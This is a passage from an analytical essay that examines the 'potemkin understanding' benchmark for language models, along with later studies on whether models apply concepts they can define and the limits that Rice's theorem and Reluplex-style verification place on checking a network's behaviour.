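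The researchers did not double the rates for generating and editing, so the models failed 40% of the time on those tasks. The LessWrong post halves all three columns, which understates these two rates by half.

The results also differ a lot between subjects. Averaging the seven models' rates, and undoing the doubling, gives these shares of wrong answers:

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
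| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The 71% probably reflects the extra conditions as much as the concepts. A model might have to write a table of payoffs for two players with three choices each, in which exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal (nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) and no number appears twice. A model could know what Pareto optimality is and still get this wrong. One of the listed conditions looks impossible to meet, because it asks for a symmetric game in which no number appears twice, and in a symmetric game both players get the same payoff whenever they make the same choice. The prompts included this kind of condition at random, and only 7 of the 224 responses involve symmetric games, so that condition can't explain much of the overall result.

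The 35% for classifying biases has a different weakness. Three psychologists judged whether each Reddit post showed a given bias, and the researchers took the majority view as correct. When the vote was two to one, the third psychologist's answer would have counted as an error if a model had given it, though that psychologist presumably still understood the bias. The models did much better at writing their own examples of biases, which didn't require guessing what a Reddit user was thinking.

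### Whether a definition is a fair keystone

The LessWrong post's main objection is that people can memorise definitions without understanding them. McCarthy made the same point about the epsilon-delta definition of continuity. If he is right, a definition isn't a keystone for people either, because some people can state it correctly and still misinterpret the concept. A model that defines a concept and then misuses it may be doing the same thing as a student who has only memorised the definition.

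Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Such a control group could have shown how far the models' error rates differ from people's. To argue that the tasks weren't too hard for people, they show failures that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they picked those examples for that purpose. The post expresses doubt that people would fail as often as the models did, and I suspect most readers would agree for many of the tasks. I would be surprised if many people who could state the triangle rule couldn't complete the triangle. But that is a guess about the easy tasks, and we still don't know what human error rate to subtract from the models' rate on the hard ones.

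The researchers checked whether a longer keystone would help. They required a correct definition plus k correct classifications, then asked whether the model could answer 10 more questions about using the concept. The share of concepts "understood" in this sense rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, which they call a modest gain.

Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, though. If a model had the same independent chance of getting each question right, a 0.40 chance of getting all ten right would mean about 91% per question, and 0.19 would mean about 85%. These estimates are rough because the figures are averages over concepts of varying difficulty, but they suggest that a model could fail this test for most concepts and still answer the large majority of questions about them correctly. Whether that counts as a lack of understanding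 depends on the pass mark, as it does in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on assuming that a correct definition shows understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, including two of OpenAI's reasoning models, to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each one was an instance. Someone who thinks that haikus run 5-8-5 syllables would write bad haikus and then approve of them. Disagreement between a model's answers and its original labels therefore points to something other than a consistent misunderstanding.

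The researchers doubled these scores too, so 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance. The average was 0.22, which means the models disagreed with themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, which means it rejected its own labels slightly more than half the time.

This result is a problem for the framework as well as for the models. An interpretation is a function, so it assigns each string one verdict. If a model generates "time and mine" as a slant rhyme and then classifies it as not being one, we can't say which interpretation the model has without deciding which response to use. It may not have a single interpretation, in which case there is no f to compare with f*. We could still measure, as separate abilities, how reliably the model classifies examples and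 how reliably it writes them.

The second procedure extends this idea to general knowledge. A model answers a question from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. If the answer is right, the model writes five more questions that test the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. Then the model marks all the answers, and every unexpected mark counts as a potemkin.

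In one example, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then generated a question about how you are related to someone whose mother's grandfather was the brother of your father's grandfather, and answered "third cousins". This was right, since the two people share great-great-grandparents, but the model marked it wrong.

The average rate was 0.62 after doubling, or 31% of marks. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the mark is an error. If it approves a wrong answer, it has made an error that the procedure misses. This reasoning is sound for counting errors, but 31% isn't a lower bound on how often the models misunderstood concepts, because an error isn't always a misunderstanding. A model that has to insert a subtle mistake may fail to insert one, and then correctly approve the result. It may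 also write an ambiguous question, or make an arithmetic mistake unrelated to the concept.

The models' scores on the two procedures also don't match. o3-mini almost never disagreed with itself about its own examples, but its potemkin rate was 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. The LessWrong post calls this puzzling, and the paper doesn't explain it. Perhaps the procedures measure different abilities, or some models are worse at writing convincing mistakes.

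Self-consistency has limited value because a system can be consistent without being accurate. *JevBench* (2026) tested 21 openly released models for consistency with 50 laws of probability and choice, and found that violations were common, especially for negations. But a reference system that ignored the question and gave every possible answer equal probability was more consistent than all the models, though no more accurate than chance. Dragonevskiy's definition of understanding has the same weakness.

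### Newer models

All the models in the potemkin experiments are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 32-concept benchmark on models from 2026. Several studies have looked for similar failures in newer systems.

The closest is *PotARCin* (2026), which uses ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. Five models first wrote the rule as a computer program, which *PotARCin* counts as correct if it gets all the puzzle's training and test examples right. The models then did other tasks with the same rule, such as judging whether a grid had changed correctly or making up a new example.

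A program is a much better keystone than a definition in English because it gives an answer for every grid. The researchers could therefore compare the model's later responses with its own program, without needing psychologists to vote. The models often contradicted their own correct programs, especially when judging examples and making new ones. *PotARCin* advises caution about some of its estimates, because only cases with a correct program count, which leaves fewer to analyse.

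This is decent evidence that models newer than those of 2024 still show a gap between stating a rule and following it. It doesn't quite show that they fail to apply a rule they have inferred, because a few example grids usually fit more than one rule, as Nina's sums fit both plus and quus. A model could infer one rule when it writes the program and another when it judges a grid.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested whether models can recognise a correct definition, which is close to the keystone. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software engineering and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that defines "the structure of a neural network and how it is trained", and the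 false version leaves out "of a neural network".

The researchers expected the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, to accept nearly all the correct definitions and miss many of the false ones. Instead, most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for reasons they had made up. Opus 4.6 was more lenient, and often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. If the test had included only false definitions, most of the models would have looked like experts, and a system that rejected everything would have gotten full marks.

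A model can reject a correct definition and still understand the term. The question was whether the definition was "correct", and a human engineer might also find fault with the wording of an official standard. An automatic procedure produced the false versions, and leaving out a phrase doesn't always make a definition wrong. So this study needs a comparison with people for the same reason that the potemkin benchmark does.

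*KLEAR* (2026) tries to separate knowing something from being able to apply it. It gave eight models questions in Korean that require the same knowledge but increasingly demanding uses of it. No model did better at the most demanding level than at the middle one. When the questions came with the relevant knowledge, all but one model got at least 83% right at the middle level, but accuracy at the top level ranged from about 63% to 94%. Adding an explanation of how to apply the knowledge raised top-level scores by 3 to 15 percentage points. Many of the errors were therefore failures to apply knowledge the model had been given. But people also find it harder to apply a rule in a complicated case than in a simple one, so this gap isn't in itself a sign of potemkins.

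For that, we would need failures that people don't have. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that such failures have persisted as models have improved. Its examples are systems that beat people at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at primary-school problems, or that answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with another that means the same to a person. If this is right, F_l still contains interpretations that F_h doesn't, and a good exam result still tells us less about a model than about a student. The gap will vary by subject, and nobody has measured it by testing people and current models side by side.

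### What computation theory adds

A tester who can't rely on a small function class might instead try to prove, by examining the program directly, that it answers every question correctly. Computer scientists have two well-known results about how far this can work.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on the function a program computes, such as adding correctly. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide which programs have it.

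No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it adds whole numbers correctly. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, discards P's output, and then adds its own two inputs. The new program adds correctly if P stops, and never gives an answer if P runs forever. Checking whether the new program adds correctly would therefore tell us whether P stops, which no procedure can do for every program.

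If U(f, T) depends only on the function, then Rice's theorem applies to it, and no checker can decide for all programs whether they understand T, however exact the definition is. But people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, they can easily prove that a program that calculates n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of the program text, some of which, such as its length, are trivial to check. And because the theorem is only about what a checker can do, it gives no reason to think that programs don't understand anything.

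Rice's theorem mostly doesn't apply to a trained network. The network takes a fixed number of steps for an input of a given length, so it always finishes, and if we limit the input length, there are only finitely many inputs to try. For the network that adds modulo 113, a laptop could quickly try all 12,769 pairs and settle exactly which ones it adds correctly. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all. An agent that can write and run its own code, with memory that grows as needed, is also closer to the programs the theorem covers.

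The second result is about proving that a network obeys a rule without trying every input. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checks whether any input within a given range makes a network break a given rule. The network is built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which units were passing on their number and which were returning zero, the whole network would be one linear calculation, and the question would be easy. But n units have up to 2^n combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

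Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. If someone finds an input that breaks the rule, anyone can check it quickly by running the network. But no known method can quickly find such an input, or show that none exists, for every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

This is a claim about the worst case. Katz and colleagues also wrote a program that avoids checking most of the combinations, and tried it on collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 units. They checked rules such as never reporting that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved that some rules held and found inputs that broke others. A proof of this kind covers infinitely many situations, which no finite list of test questions could do. Large language models have vastly more units and also use other kinds of operation,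 so exact proofs about their behaviour are not possible for now except in very restricted cases.

Verification also needs a rule to check against. For addition, we can write down f* and have a program check the learned function against it. For haikus, we would first have to decide how many syllables "fire" has. For recognizing the sunk cost fallacy in a Reddit post, the best standard Mancoridis and colleagues could find was a vote among three psychologists, and more computing power wouldn't give them a better one.
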